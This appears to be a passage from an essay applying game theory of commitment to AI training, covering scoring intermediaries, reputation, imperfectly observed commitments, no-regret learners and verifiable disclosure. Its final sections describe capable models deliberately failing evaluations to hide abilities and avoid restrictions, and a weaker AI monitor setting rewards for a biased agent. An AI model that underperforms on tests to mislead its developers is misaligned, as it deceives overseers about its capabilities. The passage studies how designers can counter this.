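Another option is to withhold the evidence from the decision-maker who would misuse it. In the work by Ball that Frankel and Kartik discuss, an intermediary commits to a formula for combining several features into one score. The decision-maker sees only the score and uses it however seems best. This achieves little with a single feature. If the intermediary reports 0.59 times the observation, the decision-maker can multiply the report by 1.26 to restore the tempting sensitivity of 0.74.

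When an intermediary combines several features into one score, the decision-maker can't change their relative weights. The teacher who weights the exam at slightly over one third, to make studying worthwhile, would like to return to weights of 0.2 and 0.8 once the students have studied. If an exam office combines the marks and reports only the total, the teacher can rescale the total but can't reweight the marks, so studying is still more worthwhile than cheating. The intermediary still has to keep to the weights it announced. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball's intermediary wants the same thing as the decision-maker, so after the exam it would have the same reason to change the weights.

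Reputation can hold an evaluator to a rule if agents notice when the evaluator breaks it. In the simplest case of Frankel and Kartik's model, breaking the rule once gains the evaluator 0.031, while being believed is worth 0.028 every round. If agents find out after one round and never trust the evaluator again, keeping the rule is worthwhile for an evaluator who values the next round at least 52% as much as the current one. If they take five rounds to find out, that figure rises to 88%. Reputation is harder to build with a model in training, because the model has information about how a developer treated earlier models only if its training data or instructions contain that history.

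### Does the agent have to know the rule?

A promise might have no value if agents can't observe it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's move removes the advantage of moving first. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example, with the payoffs below. The leader can hold to a rule or relax it, and the follower can yield or resist. The leader's payoff is listed first.

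| Leader | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Relaxes | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Relaxing always earns the leader 1 more than holding, so if both move at once, the leader relaxes, the follower resists and the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader holds, the follower yields and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower misreads the move 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader will hold should treat any sign of relaxing as a misreading, and yield anyway. But then the leader can relax and get 6. So the leader can't always hold in equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the leader relaxes and gets 4.

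A reply by van Damme and Hurkens (1997), *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. There is also an equilibrium where the leader holds 99% of the time, and the follower always yields after seeing it hold and yields about half the time after seeing it relax. The leader then averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. With 10% noise, the average is still about 4.88. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that in almost all games of this type, at least one outcome with perfect observation survives a little noise.

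Theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for money, with a new partner each round. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders held in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 held in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session at that noise level, 9 of 11 held in each of the last three rounds.

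The leaders kept their advantage because followers mostly believed the signal. Among followers who saw a signal that the leader had held, only 7.5% resisted. A perfectly rational follower who expected the leader to relax would have ignored the signal. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports a similar pattern in theory. If looking at the leader's move lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, commitment loses its value in many standard games under perfect rationality, but regains it under less than full rationality.

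A model trained by trial and error doesn't need to see the feedback rule. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a leader who plays many rounds against a learner with vanishing external regret, meaning that in the long run the learner does about as well as its best single action would have. They prove that, under mild conditions, the leader can get almost its full Stackelberg payoff by playing a fixed strategy without announcing it.

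The proof adjusts the leader's strategy slightly, so that the response the leader wants is strictly best for the learner. A learner that often chose another response would build up regret, so it can choose one only rarely. In the example, a leader who always holds gives the learner 2 for yielding and 1 for resisting, so the learner comes to yield without having seen a rule or believed a promise.

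However, a learner that goes by experience is also slow to notice a broken rule. Suppose the leader holds to the rule for 1,000 rounds and then relaxes it. In the learner's experience, yielding is by then about 1,000 points ahead of resisting, and each further round reduces that lead by only 1. A learner that chooses whatever has worked best on average will therefore keep yielding for nearly another 1,000 rounds, while the leader collects 6 a round. The leader averages about 5.5 over the whole period.

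That average is no better than an honest leader could get here by committing to hold at random slightly more than half the time. Deng and colleagues prove that this is the limit when the learner has two actions. When the learner has three or more, a leader can sometimes beat every fixed strategy by manipulating the learner's experience over time. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that such a plan may lead the learner into situations that a fixed strategy would never produce. Learners with a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, can't be exploited this way.

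For AI training, this suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit of commitment by keeping the rule in place while the model learns. The result assumes that the learner gives up on actions that do worse than an alternative, which a large model may not do if it never tries the alternative. It also assumes only one learner, and a developer who trains a solver and an auditor together has two. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than the Stackelberg payoff.

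### When a promise adds nothing

In Frankel and Kartik's model, agents can show any result with enough effort or money, but some evidence can't be faked at all. For example, an agent may be able to hide a failed test but not produce a certificate for a test it never passed.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of agent: those with a certificate, whose quality is 9; those with no record, whose quality is 6; and those with a record of failure, whose quality is 3. All of them want a high score, and the evaluator wants scores to match quality. Agents with a record of failure hide it, so the agents who show nothing have an average quality of 4.5. The evaluator therefore gives 9 to agents who show a certificate and 4.5 to agents who show nothing.

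The evaluator couldn't improve on this by making a promise, and it faces no temptation to break one. To get agents to reveal failures, it would have to score a failure at least as high as silence. The most accurate scores that satisfy this are 4.5 for both, which gives every agent the score it already had. Lowering the score for a certificate wouldn't reduce faking either, because nobody can fake one.

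*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) credits this line of work to Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019). The first paper asked when voluntary disclosure leads to the same outcome as a committed reward rule, and the second extended the idea to a broader class of problems.

The example depends on the agents deciding only what to reveal. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, the agent can also hide a failure but can't fake a success. Yet committing to a scoring rule raised the true value from −2.5 to 1, because the scores affected whether the agent attempted the installation.

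Bergemann and colleagues study AI agents that act as well as report, and assume the designer can commit. The designer doesn't know what the agent wants or what it can do. An agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, by failing an evaluation on purpose, but not more capable.

In one of their applications, a developer tests a model and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are also less biased, the developer wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities. The developer then does as well as if it knew each model's abilities and bias exactly. If more capable models are more biased, the developer wants to restrict models that do well on the test, so the capable ones do badly on purpose. The best the developer can do then is give every model the same permissions, whatever the test results.

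In both cases, commitment seems to add little to how the developer uses the test results. When capable models are less biased, the developer already gives each model the permissions it would choose for that model after learning the truth. When they are more biased, every model can look weak, and a developer who made no promises would learn nothing from the test and give every model the same permissions.

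Committing to rewards can do more. In their simple setting, the developer wants the agent's action a to match the state of the world θ, while the agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The agent loses (a − θ − b)² when it misses its target. If the developer also charges it 2b for each unit of a, the agent does best by choosing θ. With a bias of 0.5, the charge is 1 per unit, and the developer can set it without knowing θ.

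This promise is easy to keep because, in the model, the developer cares only about the action and loses nothing by giving or withholding reward. But the developer has to know the agent's bias. If the bias is actually zero, the same charge makes the agent choose 0.5 too low. Bergemann and colleagues suggest leaving the choice of reward to a weaker AI monitor that can observe the bias. They construct a set of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. The monitor will always pick one that leads the agent to the right action, even if the monitor has its own bias that the developer doesn't know.
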